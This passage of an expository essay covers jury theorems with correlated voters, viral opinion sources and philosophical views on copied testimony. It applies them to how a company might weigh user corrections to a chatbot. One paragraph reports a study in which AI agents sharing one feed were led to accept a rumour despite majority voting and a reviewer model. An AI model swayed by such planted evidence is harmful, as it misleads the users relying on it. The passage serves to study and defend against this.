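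### Correlated votes that help and correlated votes that hurt

Krishna Ladha was among the first to work out how much correlation between voters Condorcet's theorem allows. According to Pivato's survey, Ladha proved in 1992 that the majority of a very large group is still almost certain to be right if the average covariance between voters is small enough. In 1993 Ladha considered statistically interchangeable voters. In a very large group, this amounts to assuming that voters judge independently once we fix some shared factor, such as common information.

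Ladha and Sven Berg also studied opinions that spread by contagion. In one version, each judgment is a draw from an urn, and whoever draws a ball puts it back along with another of the same colour, so an early error makes later errors more likely. If the urn starts with three balls for the truth and two for the error, the first person is right 60% of the time. The majority of a very large group is right about 69% of the time, which is better than one person but far from certainty. This agrees with what Berg and Ladha proved for such urns in general.

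More people can also make things worse. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, use a model in which every pair of jurors has the same correlation and there are no further links among three or more of them. The majority's accuracy is then what it would be with independent jurors, minus a penalty of

½(n − 1) × ρ × (p − ½) × D

where *D* is the rate at which an independent jury's accuracy rises with *p*. The penalty grows with the size of the jury, and it can grow faster than the benefit of extra members. For a competence of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives the following results.

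| Jurors | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

Here the best jury has three members, and a jury of nine does worse than one person. The urn model has the same competence and a similar correlation (1/6), yet larger groups do better in it. So the average competence and average correlation aren't enough to determine whether extra people help. That also depends on how errors cluster in larger groups, which is much harder to measure.

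Kaniovski and Zaigraev say their model suits committees better than electorates. The maximum correlation it allows between jurors shrinks as the jury grows. It is about 2/(n − 1) for n jurors, or 0.002 for 1,001. The model therefore applies better to a company's review of user corrections than to the corrections themselves. If a company sends a disputed answer to nine reviewers who all trained on the same manual, it could do worse than if it had asked three of them, or even one.

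### When weak correlation does little harm

Whether a tiny correlation between users is harmless depends on the size of the crowd and on how far people's competence is above one half. Users of a popular chatbot live in different countries and read different things, so the correlation between two random users may be tiny, but that alone doesn't make it harmless.

A small correlation between people's errors hardly matters in a small group. If each pair of n people has correlation ρ, the variance of the vote share is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. A correlation of 0.001 adds only about 2% to the variance for 20 people, but makes it 11 times as large for 10,000. Calculations that assume independence therefore have the largest errors for the large crowds on which the optimist relies.

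A large crowd's reliability depends on whether common causes ever push competence below one half. As Aksu notes, if competence always stays above one half, correlation only slows the crowd's approach to the truth. If it sometimes falls below, the majority gets those questions wrong, however many people vote.

The standard deviation of competence across questions is √(ρp(1 − p)). With an average competence p of 0.6 and a correlation ρ of 0.01, it is about 0.05, so one half is about two standard deviations below the average. If competence roughly follows a bell curve, it falls below one half on about 2% of questions. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

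| Correlation | Questions that mislead most people, average competence 0.51 | Questions that mislead most people, average competence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 42% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 26% | almost none |
| 0.0001 | 2% | almost none |

So a correlation of 0.01 is fairly harmless when people are right 60% of the time, but it does serious damage when they are right only 51% of the time. If their advantage over a coin flip is a tenth as large, the correlation has to be about a hundred times weaker to do as little damage. The classic theorem's most striking implication, that ten thousand people who are barely better than a coin flip can be trusted, therefore holds only if almost nothing influences them in common.

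The bell curve may also understate how many questions mislead people. Suppose competence is 0.6 on nearly every question, but a rumour lowers it to 0.1 on one question in a thousand. The correlation is again only about 0.001, and the table shows almost no misleading questions at that level. Yet one question in a thousand misleads nearly everyone. Most of the answers that a large crowd rejects will still be wrong if the chatbot gets one answer in a hundred wrong, because *e* is then ten times *m*. But if it gets only one in ten thousand wrong, most of the rejected answers will be right. A company that looks only at the answers with the most objections will also meet misleading questions far more often than once in a thousand.

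Pivato gives a condition under which a large enough group is still reliable even when some people's errors are strongly correlated. Each person must still tend towards the truth, and the average covariance between people's errors must shrink to zero as the group grows. Suppose 10,000 users form 500 groups of 20 friends, with a correlation of 0.5 between friends' errors and none between strangers'. Their effective number is 10,000/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 950. Doubling the users to 20,000 in such groups doubles the effective number to about 1,900, so there is no ceiling. The average covariance shrinks because new users form new groups, which makes two random users less likely to be friends.

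Pivato shows that the condition holds in many social networks where only people with a direct link have correlated errors. The average number of links per person can grow with the population, as long as it grows more slowly, and a few people can have enormous numbers of contacts. Negative correlation helps too, for example when rival camps make opposite mistakes.

But when a cause reaches a fixed share of all users, the average covariance need not shrink as the crowd grows, so Pivato's theorem no longer guarantees that the majority will be right. For example, if a tenth of users have watched the same misleading video, both users in about 1% of all pairs have watched it, whether the chatbot has ten thousand users or a billion.

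## One viral source, worked through

A video that a tenth of users have watched limits how much evidence a large crowd can provide, but the majority can still be right, depending on how many people repeat what the video says and how well everyone else judges. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) introduced the standard model of this situation in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, which covers both juries and machines that run as long as most of their parts work.

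The model has one shared source, which the jury literature calls an opinion leader. It could be a video, an article, another chatbot or, as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) suggests, an advertising campaign. The company asks a random sample of users whether the chatbot's answer is wrong. The source supports either yes or no. Each user repeats the source's position with probability π, the following rate, and otherwise judges alone with competence *p*.

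Boland and his co-authors assumed that the source is exactly as accurate as the users, so copying doesn't change anyone's individual accuracy. A user who would be right 60% of the time alone is still right 60% of the time when repeating a source with the same accuracy. Copying only affects how often users are right or wrong together.

### Why the correlation is π²

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, worked out how strong a correlation the source creates. The result follows from comparing two users. With probability π² they both repeat the source, and then both are right with probability *p*. Otherwise at least one of them judges alone, their answers are independent, and both are right with probability p². Overall, the probability that both are right is

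π²p + (1 − π²)p² = p² + π²p(1 − p)

For two independent users it would be p², so the covariance is π²p(1 − p). Dividing by the variance of one user's score, p(1 − p), gives

ρ = π²

If a tenth of users repeat the video, the correlation is only 0.01. If 30% repeat it, the correlation is 0.09.

### When the source is wrong

If the source is right, the expected share of users who are right is π + (1 − π)*p*. If the source is wrong, only people who judge alone can be right, and the share is (1 − π)*p*. The first share is above one half whenever *p* is, so the majority of a large crowd can be wrong only when the source is wrong.

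With a competence of 0.6, the second share is 0.6(1 − π), which drops below one half once π passes 1/6. For any competence above one half, the threshold is

π = (2p − 1) / 2p

The threshold is about 2% for a competence of 0.51, 9% for 0.55 and 33% for 0.75. Karge credits it to Spiekermann and Goodin's *Courts of many minds* (2012), which uses the jury theorem to assess three approaches to interpreting a constitution.

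At π = 0.1, the majority of a huge crowd is still right whether or not the source is, because about 64% of users are right if the source is right and 54% if it is wrong. At π = 0.3, the shares are 72% and 42%, so the majority is right only when the source is. The majority's accuracy is then 0.6, the same as a single user's.

| People in the group | Chance of a correct majority, π = 0 | π = 0.1 | π = 0.3 |
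|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 1,001 | above 0.999 | above 0.99 | 0.60 |

At π = 0.3, the best group has 15 people and is right about 68% of the time. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, a study of animal groups, explains why accuracy rises and then falls as groups grow. Adding members to a small group helps because their separate errors cancel, but in a larger group the shared source increasingly decides the outcome. Chance often gives the people who judge alone enough votes to defeat a wrong source in a group of 11, but almost never in a group of 1,001.

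Just below the threshold, the majority becomes more reliable as the crowd grows, but slowly. At π = 0.15, 51% of users are right when the source is wrong, so on those questions the crowd must be as large as if each member were barely better than a coin flip.

*To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) extends the threshold to questions with several possible answers. Among people who judge alone, Δp is the share who choose the right answer minus the share who choose the most popular wrong one. A large crowd still finds the right answer as long as π is below Δp/(Δp + 1). When 40% choose the right answer and 20% choose each wrong one, the threshold is again 1/6. Below the threshold, the crowd finds the right answer however bad the source is, even if the source knows the right answer and always gives a wrong one.

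### Why eleven independent people would do better

With a correlation of 0.09, even the largest crowd has an effective number of only about 11. The majority of eleven independent people with a competence of 0.6 is correct 75% of the time, but at π = 0.3 the majority of a huge crowd is correct 60% of the time.

The effective number matches only the average and the spread of the vote share. At π = 0.3, the average share of users who are right is 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. In a large crowd, the share is close to 72% on six questions in ten and close to 42% on the other four, with almost nothing in between. The 75% figure comes from assuming a bell curve with the same average and spread, which would put a quarter of the shares below one half.

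At π = 0.1 the effective number understates the crowd's accuracy, as it did for the crowd whose competence was 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.6 on the rest. The effective number never exceeds 100, but the crowd approaches perfect accuracy as it grows.

### What the exact share can show

A company that knows π and *p* can do better than follow the majority. The table gives the share of a large crowd that would back the correction at *p* = 0.6 and π = 0.3.

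| | Source is right | Source is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correction is true | 72% | 42% |
| Correction is false | 28% | 58% |

If 58% of users back the correction, it is false, because a true correction would have the support of either 72% or 42%. By the same reasoning, a correction that only 42% of users support is true, even though most users reject it.

When the source backs a false correction, 30% of users repeat it. The other 70% judge independently, and 40% of them, or 28% of all users, also support the correction. Counting the copies gives the correction a 58% majority, even though 60% of the independent users reject it.

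The same reading is less decisive in a small sample. Suppose 58 of 100 users back the correction, and the company doesn't know which side the source took. If the users were independent, this vote would favour the correction by about 657 to 1. If 30% of them repeat the source, the same vote is evidence against the correction, by about 44 to 1, while a vote of 72 to 28 would favour it by about 100 to 1.

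A cruder method is to disregard close votes. Winklmayr, Kao and colleagues (2020), in *The wisdom of stalemates*, applied the same model to groups of animals that share one cue and also gather their own information. In their simulations, each animal adopts the majority view among its neighbours until the group agrees or reaches a stalemate. Groups that agreed were right more often than a simple majority vote, because the initial vote tends to be closer when the shared cue is wrong, and close votes tend to end in stalemate.

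A company that ignored every result in the table between 40% and 60% would act only on the 72% and 28% results, and would be right both times. It would reach no verdict on the four questions in ten where the source is wrong. This method doesn't need an exact value of π, but it works poorly when nearly everyone copies the source. At π = 0.9, a correction that the source supports gets 96% support from users if it is true and 94% if it is false.

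### When nobody knows how many people copied

Suppose the company knows that the source backs the correction. If users who judge alone were evenly split, the correction would have the support of everyone who copied and half of everyone else, or

π + (1 − π)/2 = (1 + π)/2

As long as *p* is above one half, a share above the dividing line is evidence for the correction and a share below it is evidence against. At π = 0.3 the line is 65%, so 58% counted against the correction.

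But suppose that only one user in eight copies (π = 0.125) and competence is 0.52. If the source is right, the correction gets 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.52, or 58% of the votes. If the source is wrong, it gets 54.5%. A 58% majority therefore shows that the correction is true, whereas at π = 0.3 and p = 0.6 it showed that the correction was false. The change happens at π = 0.16, so a company that knew only that π was between 10% and 30% would learn little from a 58% majority, however many people voted.

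If the company doesn't know which side the source took, it also needs a good estimate of *p*. At π = 0.3, a share of 58% could come from users with a competence of 0.6 and a source that wrongly backs the correction, or from users with a competence of 0.83 and a source that wrongly opposes it.

Corrections that users volunteer are harder to interpret than survey responses, because people who saw the video may be more likely to object. Suppose the AI gives a right answer, 10% of users repeat a video that says it is wrong, and the rest have a competence of 0.6. If the people who repeat the video are ten times as likely to write in as others who think the answer is wrong, they send about 74% of the corrections. The share of users who watched the video would then be a poor guide to the share of corrections that are copies.

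When π is uncertain, overwhelming agreement can also be weaker evidence than a modest majority. Suppose that on nine questions in ten, all users judge alone with a competence of 0.6, while on the tenth, 90% of them repeat a source with the same competence. If 62 of 100 users back a correction, they almost certainly judged alone, and the odds favour the correction by nearly 17,000 to 1. If 95 of 100 back it, most of them almost certainly repeated the source, and the odds are only about 1.5 to 1, the same as if one user had backed it.

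Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. In their example, witnesses pick out a guilty suspect about half the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. If the line-up is biased, they pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds of guilt, if one line-up in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. If only one in ten thousand is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. The researchers see the same idea in a rule of the ancient Jewish high court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to condemn.

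### Better sources and rival sources

A source can be more or less competent than the people who repeat it. Karge shows that if the source has competence p̂ and each user repeats it with probability π, the covariance between two users is π²p̂(1 − p̂), whatever the users' own competence. A source that is always wrong therefore creates no correlation. But if users have a competence of 0.6 and each has a 30% chance of repeating that source, each user's chance of being right falls to 0.42, and the majority of a large crowd is almost always wrong. A company that measured only the correlation between users would not detect this.

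A more reliable source can also make a large crowd less reliable, if more people follow it. Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, consider voters with a competence of 0.55, for whom the threshold is about 9%. If 20% of voters follow a source that is right 80% of the time, a huge crowd is right 80% of the time. If only 5% follow a source that is right 60% of the time, the crowd is almost always right, because there are too few followers to change the majority when the source is wrong.

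In a small crowd, the more reliable source can still be preferable. Cato and Inoue compared a source that is right 70% of the time and followed by 7% of people with the one that is right 60% of the time and followed by 5%. In groups of up to about 139 people, the majority was more likely to be right with the first source. Each user who knows that the source is more reliable does best to follow it. If they all do, the company receives thousands of copies of one opinion. That opinion may be good, but the company could have got the same evidence by checking the source.

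Several sources usually do less harm than one. Suppose again that competence is 0.6 and 30% of users copy, but the copiers divide equally between two sources that err independently. If one source is right and the other is wrong, 57% of users are right. The majority of a large crowd is now wrong only when both sources are wrong, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 84%. With three such sources, it is about 94%.

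Two sources that always disagree are better still, provided neither is much more popular than the other. If 20% of users follow one and 10% follow the other, at least 52% of users are right whichever source is wrong. If 25% follow one and 5% follow the other, only 47% are right when the more popular source is wrong, so the majority gets it wrong.

These benefits disappear if the sources repeat one another. Karge and colleagues point out that in the worst case, when all the sources agree, the crowd behaves as if there were only one source. Ten videos based on the same mistaken post count as one source, even if each has its own audience.

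### When the AI system learned from the same source

The chatbot may have learned its answer from the same source that users repeat. In that case, everyone who repeats the source agrees with the chatbot, so the source prevents true corrections rather than producing false ones.

Suppose a popular website misquotes a novel, the chatbot gives the website's version, and 30% of users repeat it. The rest judge alone with a competence of 0.6. Only 42% of users will say the answer is wrong, so a company that waits for a majority will never fix it. If the website were right, 28% would object. The dividing line therefore falls to (1 − π)/2, or 35%, and a correction supported by 42% of a large crowd is strong evidence of an error. The company should give no weight to users who repeat the website, because their agreement with the chatbot only shows that both used the same page.

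Asking more AI systems may not help either if they read the same material. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested groups of AI agents that shared one feed. The agents' acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% when they decided by majority vote, and also when another model reviewed their conclusions, even though the reviewer could see the original material. The paper recommends recording which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent has added, so that later agents can tell repetition from independent support.

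## Whether a copied opinion adds anything

In the model of the viral video, people who copy the video would repeat it just as readily if it were wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether a copied opinion is always worthless as evidence. Most of them write about a novice who must decide which of several disagreeing experts to believe. A company that can't tell whether its chatbot's answer is wrong faces a similar problem when it reads users' corrections.

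### The guru and the followers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Goldman argues that once we know what the guru thinks, the followers' agreement shouldn't change our opinion at all, even if the guru is reliable and the followers, who hold the same opinions, are therefore reliable too. As Goldman reads it, a 1981 model by the philosophers Lehrer and Wagner instead counts every follower as another reliable witness. In that model, we move our opinion towards that of anyone who does better than a random guess, so a guru with more followers influences us more.

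The proof compares the evidence from the guru alone with the evidence from the guru and a follower together. Let H be the claim that the chatbot's answer is wrong, G the event that the guru says so, and F the event that a follower says so. The likelihood ratio of the two statements is

P(G and F | H) / P(G and F | not H) = [P(G | H) / P(G | not H)] × [P(F | G and H) / P(F | G and not H)]

where the vertical bar means "given". The first fraction on the right is the evidence from the guru alone, and the second is what the follower adds. A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru, whether the guru is right or wrong. The second fraction is then 1/1, so the follower's agreement leaves the odds unchanged.

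A follower who repeats only 80% of the guru's claims, or 40%, also adds nothing, as long as true and false claims are equally likely to be repeated. The fraction is then 0.8/0.8 or 0.4/0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Alexandra (2014) gives the example of Charles, who hears a claim from Andrew and then hears it again from Bob, who took Andrew's word for it. If Bob's report makes Charles more confident, Charles has in effect counted the same evidence twice.

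A follower does add evidence if

P(F | G and H) > P(F | G and not H)

which means that the follower is more likely to repeat the guru's claim if it is true. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The follower may have evidence that doesn't come from the guru at all, like a second eyewitness to an accident. Or the follower may listen to the guru's reasons, think of objections that the guru never considered, and agree only after finding answers to them.

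Many copiers fall between these cases and the blind follower. In the earlier example, where 30% of users repeat a video, a user agrees with the video 72% of the time when it is true and 58% of the time when it is false. The ratio is 0.72/0.58, or about 1.24, compared with 1.5 for a user who always judges alone.

Goldman accepts that when nearly all the experts agree, a novice may be justified in siding with them if the novice has reason to think that each is reliable and at least partly independent. But a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or depend less on each other. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, their numbers wouldn't give a novice good reason to believe them, partly because creationists depend more on the leaders of their movement.

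Other philosophers have treated the need for independence as obvious. Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, calls it "completely uncontroversial" that another outside opinion should move us only as far as it is independent of opinions we have already counted. Elga thinks people should usually give some ground when an equally good judge disagrees with them. Thomas Kelly is less inclined to give ground but agrees about independence. He wrote in 2010 that a few people who reach a belief separately can be better evidence for it than millions who don't. In his example, the case for a religion would be no stronger if its followers had had more children.

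### Good judges of meteorologists

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general, because the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain the objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the dispute. Goldman assumes that a follower's agreement can't change how likely the expert is to be right. But these probabilities measure what it is rational for the novice to believe, and the novice may not know how good the expert is. If sensible people choose to follow the expert, their choice is evidence about the expert's quality.

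Coady's example is a weather forecast. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may know nothing about the weather, but they may know whose forecasts have turned out well.

A calculation shows how much such people can add. Say that half of all video channels are careful and right 95% of the time, while the other half are right only 50% of the time. A video from an unknown channel says that a chatbot's answer is wrong. The probability of this is 0.725 if the answer is wrong (the average of 0.95 and 0.5) and 0.275 if it is right, so the video has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. Viewers have some idea of which channels are careful. They repeat 80% of what a careful channel says and 40% of what a careless one says, but never check a particular claim. If one viewer repeats the video, the ratio becomes

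(½ × 0.95 × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.4) / (½ × 0.05 × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.48 / 0.12 = 4

The viewer has raised the ratio from 2.6 to 4 without knowing anything about the question. If five viewers watch the video and all five repeat it, the ratio is about 15. But it can never exceed 19, the ratio for a channel the company knows to be careful (0.95/0.05), because these viewers can show only that the channel is careful, and careful channels still make mistakes.

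Goldman's own formula gives the same result. To someone who doesn't know the channel, a viewer has a 66% chance of repeating the video if it is right and a 44% chance if it is wrong, because accurate videos are more likely than inaccurate ones to come from a careful channel. By that test the viewer does discriminate between true and false claims, though only by choosing whom to trust. Coady's followers are therefore a counterexample only if "non-discriminating" describes how they treat each claim from a channel they have chosen, rather than how well their agreement tracks the truth from the company's point of view. On either reading, a company that gave them no weight would be ignoring evidence.

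Coady says the failure of Goldman's principle also matters for rumours, which Goldman had used as an example of worthless repetition. Goldman's reason was that hearing the same story from more people shouldn't make it more credible if they all accepted it uncritically. Coady's argument implies that wide circulation can be evidence for a rumour, even if nobody who passed it on saw the event, provided they were careful about whose stories they repeated. Wide circulation isn't evidence for a rumour that people share because it is funny or alarming, since they would have shared it whether or not it was true.

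Coady does find some truth in Goldman's principle, and uses the economics of information cascades to explain it. Imagine that users comment one after another under a post about a chatbot's answer, and that each has a private clue that is right 60% of the time. The first two follow their own clues and say the answer is wrong. The third should now agree with them even if her own clue says the answer is right, because two clues outweigh one. The same is true of everyone after her. From the third comment on, each person would have written the same thing whatever their clue, so their comments add no evidence. The first two commenters will both be mistaken 16% of the time, and then the whole thread will be wrong even though everyone in it behaved sensibly.

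Coady's conclusion is a qualified defence of going by the numbers.

### Critical followers and parrots

Jennifer Lackey rejected the principle in 2013 for a different reason. Her argument concerns epistemic peers, people who know the evidence on a question equally well and are equally good at assessing it. Suppose someone has already taken account of one peer's opinion and then learns that a second peer agrees. On the usual view, the second opinion counts only if it is independent of the first. Lackey argues that it can count even if it rests entirely on the first, provided that the second peer relied on the first critically.

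Lackey means by this that the person considers how reliable the source is, watches for contrary evidence, and compares the claim with what they already believe. She calls this autonomous dependence and regards it as the minimum for a rational belief.

Alves and Posselt give an example with three food analysts. A person who can't eat gluten falls ill after eating a pizza. Catarina and Daniel test a sample, and Catarina finds gluten while Daniel finds none. Abigail, who wasn't there for the test, listens to both explanations and sides with Catarina, whose work she knows. Abigail's belief depends completely on Catarina's, but she would have rejected the result if it had conflicted with what she knows about food analysis. She also has evidence that Catarina is competent, and she takes some responsibility for the result by repeating it. According to Lackey, the patient now has more reason to believe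 there was gluten than if only Catarina had said so.

Lackey agrees that Abigail's opinion adds nothing if she would have accepted anything Catarina said, as a baby accepts whatever its parents say. But in that case Abigail isn't forming beliefs rationally, so she isn't a peer of the other two. We can ignore her opinion because she is a bad judge, without any special rule about copied opinions.

The comment thread is a difficult case for this view. The third commenter relies on the other two critically, weighing the evidence carefully and rightly trusting two people over one, but she still adds nothing to what they said. Lackey could answer that a critical commenter would have dissented if her own evidence had been strong enough. That would give her agreement some weight, but only because she might have disagreed, which is the idea behind Barnett's reply.

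### The copied logic exam

*Belief Dependence* (Barnett 2019) begins with a student who cheats on a logic exam. The student can see the answers of three classmates, who are equally good at logic. Anna has written that a statement is false, while Beth and Chad have written that it is true. With two against one, the student should go with Beth and Chad. But if the student saw Chad copy from Beth, the student seems to have no reason to prefer their answer to Anna's.

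Lackey would say that Chad's agreement adds some evidence if he looked for mistakes in Beth's answer or checked that she was good at logic. If he copied blindly, she would say that he is not Beth's peer.

Barnett replies that the last step depends on what makes two people peers. They could be equally likely to form rational beliefs or equally likely to form true ones. The two usually go together, but a student who regularly makes a pair of errors that cancel out gets the same marks as one who makes none. Lackey has rationality in mind, and Elga accuracy. Someone who blindly copies Beth is much less rational than she is but exactly as accurate, because they give the same answers. On Elga's definition Chad is still a peer, so we need some principle about copying to explain why his opinion doesn't count.

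### Millions of people with one method

Barnett's other example avoids this ambiguity because everyone in it is both rational and accurate. People are judging whether a passing chicken is male or female. Dawn goes by its head movements and says it is female. Millions of other people go by its strut and say it is male. Both methods are right 90% of the time, everyone has equally good evidence for their own method, and nobody misapplies it. How confident should an onlooker be that the chicken is male?

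Barnett's answer is 50%. The methods disagree about this chicken, so one of them is wrong. Because they are equally reliable, the head method is the only one wrong about as often as the strut method is, and nothing suggests which is wrong here. The millions of people who agree all used the same method, so one person's opinion would have been equally good evidence.

Barnett notes that everyone could know both methods and just happen to use different ones on this occasion. This answers the objection that Dawn isn't a peer of the others because her evidence for her method differs from theirs. The example also works without Dawn. If everyone uses the strut method, an onlooker should be 90% confident after hearing one person and still 90% confident after hearing a million.

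None of these people copied anyone, and they may have discovered the method separately. The example is an extreme case of a common cause, so a company can't determine whether users' opinions are independent just by asking whether the users influenced one another.

The assumption that nobody misapplies the method matters. If each person has a 5% chance of a slip that reverses the method's answer, one person is right 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%, of the time. In a large crowd, the majority vote outweighs the slips and is right 90% of the time. The extra people help a little, but only by revealing the answer the method gives when applied correctly.

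### Could anyone have predicted it?

Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if, before hearing it, we could have predicted it with certainty from an opinion we have already counted. If Chad always copies Beth, we can predict his answer from hers. The same holds for two people who use the strut method.

The same is true of a contrarian who always writes the opposite of what Beth writes. We can predict his disagreement as easily as a copier's agreement, so we should give it as little weight.

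The test also handles Lackey's cases. If Chad checks Beth's answer for mistakes and sometimes corrects one, we can't be sure in advance that they will agree, so his agreement adds something. His agreement would add nothing if he looked for mistakes but never changed anything, because we could then be sure he would agree.

The case is harder when Chad copies Beth only after judging her reliable. If we don't yet know how he judged her, his agreement is informative because it shows that he approved of her. Once we know that he approved, we can predict his answer, so the test implies that it adds nothing, and Barnett accepts this. Chad's approval is still evidence that Beth is right, but it would be equally good evidence if he fell ill and missed the exam. Similarly, a company that already knew how much viewers trusted a channel would learn nothing more from seeing them repeat its videos.

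This explains what is right in Coady's argument while keeping the principle. The followers' choice of whom to trust is evidence, and their repetition of an opinion is useful only if it reveals that choice.

An opinion adds nothing if we can predict it with certainty, but some unpredictable opinions add nothing either. Barnett imagines that Chad rolls a die before each question. Chad copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, and then he writes the opposite. If Beth is right 5/6 of the time, Chad is right 72% of the time, and we can't be certain what he will write. Yet once we know Beth's answer, we learn only about the die from his. Barnett treats this as a mixture of two defects, since Chad's answer depends partly on an opinion we already have and partly on something irrelevant.

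Goldman's formula covers the case directly. Chad agrees with Beth 5/6 of the time whether she is right or wrong, so the fraction is 1. The formula is the more useful of the two tests for a company, because real users are rarely predictable with certainty. Very few people repeat every video they watch, and their repetition adds support only if they are less likely to repeat a false video than a true one.

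The order in which we learn the opinions also matters. Barnett compares Chad's answer to a photocopy, which is useless to someone who has the original, although the original may still be useful to someone who has the photocopy. If a company has never seen the video, the first user who repeats it provides evidence, because the company learns the video's claim from that correction, but the next 999 users who repeat it provide no further evidence.

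A user can also rely on a video for some questions and use their own judgment on others. Barnett therefore says that we should assess particular opinions for dependence, rather than people. In one example, Chad copies Beth's answer when she is 90% confident, the highest she ever is, and works the problem out himself when she is less sure. His agreement with her adds evidence only when he has worked the problem out himself. Similarly, a programmer might repeat a claim about emoji without checking it but run a disputed piece of code before objecting to it.

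### Between a copy and a second opinion

The four views agree most clearly about followers who repeat true claims more often than false ones. Suppose Beth answers yes-or-no questions correctly 5/6 of the time and the prior odds are even. Her answer has a likelihood ratio of (5/6)/(1/6), or 5, so it is about 83% likely to be right. Chad copies her answer, but if she is wrong, he has a 50% chance of finding and correcting the mistake. He therefore repeats all of her right answers and half of her wrong ones, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5, or 2. When he agrees with her, the combined odds that their answer is right are 10 to 1, or about 91%.

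Chad meets Goldman's condition because he is more likely to agree with Beth when she is right than when she is wrong. He relies on her critically, as Lackey requires. Chad's answer also wasn't certain in advance, which satisfies Barnett, and Coady has no reason to object either. But none of them would give Chad's agreement as much weight as that of someone who worked alone and was right as often as Beth. That person's agreement would multiply the odds by 5, bringing them to 25 to 1.

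The table compares this with other ways Chad might reach the same answer as Beth. In the second row, he copies her half the time, at random, and otherwise works alone, as accurately as Beth does.

| How Chad reaches his answer | Likelihood ratio of his agreement | Chance that their shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always copies Beth | 1 | 83% |
| Copies Beth half of the time | 1.6 | 89% |
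| Copies Beth but catches half of her mistakes | 2 | 91% |
| Works alone | 5 | 96% |

Barnett uses such differences to decide a vote of two against two. Beth and Chad, who sometimes copy each other, give one answer, and Dawn and Eric give the other. Dawn and Eric know every answer, but to hide their expertise, each rolls a die and answers wrongly on a six. All four people are right 5/6 of the time. Dawn and Eric are both wrong only when both dice come up six, which happens 1/36 of the time. Beth and Chad are both wrong more often than that because they sometimes copy each other's mistakes. With the copying rate in the table, the odds favour Dawn and Eric's answer by about 3 to 1.

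In all these examples, the agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. Barnett points out that dependence can also strengthen the evidence, for example when two people rarely make mistakes in the same area.

The approach also applies when people persuade one another. Suppose Beth's argument convinces Chad. Barnett would ask how likely Chad was to be convinced if the argument was good, and how likely if it was bad. If Beth is so charismatic that she would have convinced him even with a bad argument, his agreement adds little evidence. Similarly, if a slick video would have persuaded most viewers even if it were false, the agreement of those it persuaded is little evidence that it is true.

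### A thousand users and one video

A company finds that 1,000 users have repeated a video's claim that its chatbot's answer is wrong. Before the video appeared, the odds were 99 to 1 that the answer was right. The video comes from a channel of unknown quality, as in the earlier calculation, so its likelihood ratio is about 2.6. The company knows that ten of the 1,000 users checked the claim before repeating it, and that nobody else checked. If the claim were mistaken, each of the ten would have had a 50% chance of noticing, and anyone who noticed would have kept quiet.

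On Goldman's view, the 990 who just repeated the video add nothing to it. Each of the ten who checked has a likelihood ratio of 2, because they would repeat every true claim but only half of the false ones. If they checked in ten separate ways, together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes an error about 96% likely. But if all ten looked at the same web page, they are like the people who use the strut method. Either all of them would find the mistake there or none would, so together they only double the odds.

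Coady would look at how the 990 chose the video. The answer depends on how many people watched it, which the corrections don't include. In the earlier calculation, viewers repeated 80% of what careful channels say and 40% of what careless ones say. If 1,250 people watched the video and 1,000 repeated it, the channel is almost certainly careful, and the video's ratio rises from 2.6 to 19. If 2,500 people watched it, the same 1,000 copies show that the channel is careless, so the ratio falls to 1 and the company should ignore the video.

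The table shows how likely the chatbot's answer is to be wrong, with and without this information about the channel.

| | Unchecked copies tell the company nothing | Unchecked copies show that the channel is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checked | 3% | 16% |
| Ten users checked the same page | 5% | 28% |
| Ten users checked separately | 96% | 99.5% |

Lackey would count the ten, along with any of the 990 who had good reason to trust the channel and would have dropped the claim if contrary evidence had turned up. Lackey would not count the rest, who only repeated the claim. But Lackey doesn't say how much each of the followers who count should add, so the company can't get a figure for the table from this account.

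Barnett thinks the value of the copied corrections depends on what the company knows. If it knows that certain people repeat everything the channel says, it could have predicted their corrections. If it hasn't found the video, it couldn't have predicted them and may mistake them for separate judgments. Once it finds the video, it should reassess the corrections, even though it has already read them. Barnett says the same about the chicken example, where someone who learns only afterwards that everyone used the same method should still count their opinions as one.

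This assumes that the company would know if someone had checked the claim and found a mistake. Suppose twenty viewers checked, ten found a mistake and said nothing, and the other ten missed it and wrote in. The company would still receive 1,000 corrections, ten of them from people who had checked, but the video would be false. To learn anything from those ten corrections, the company would need to ask viewers who didn't write in.

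### What remains disputed

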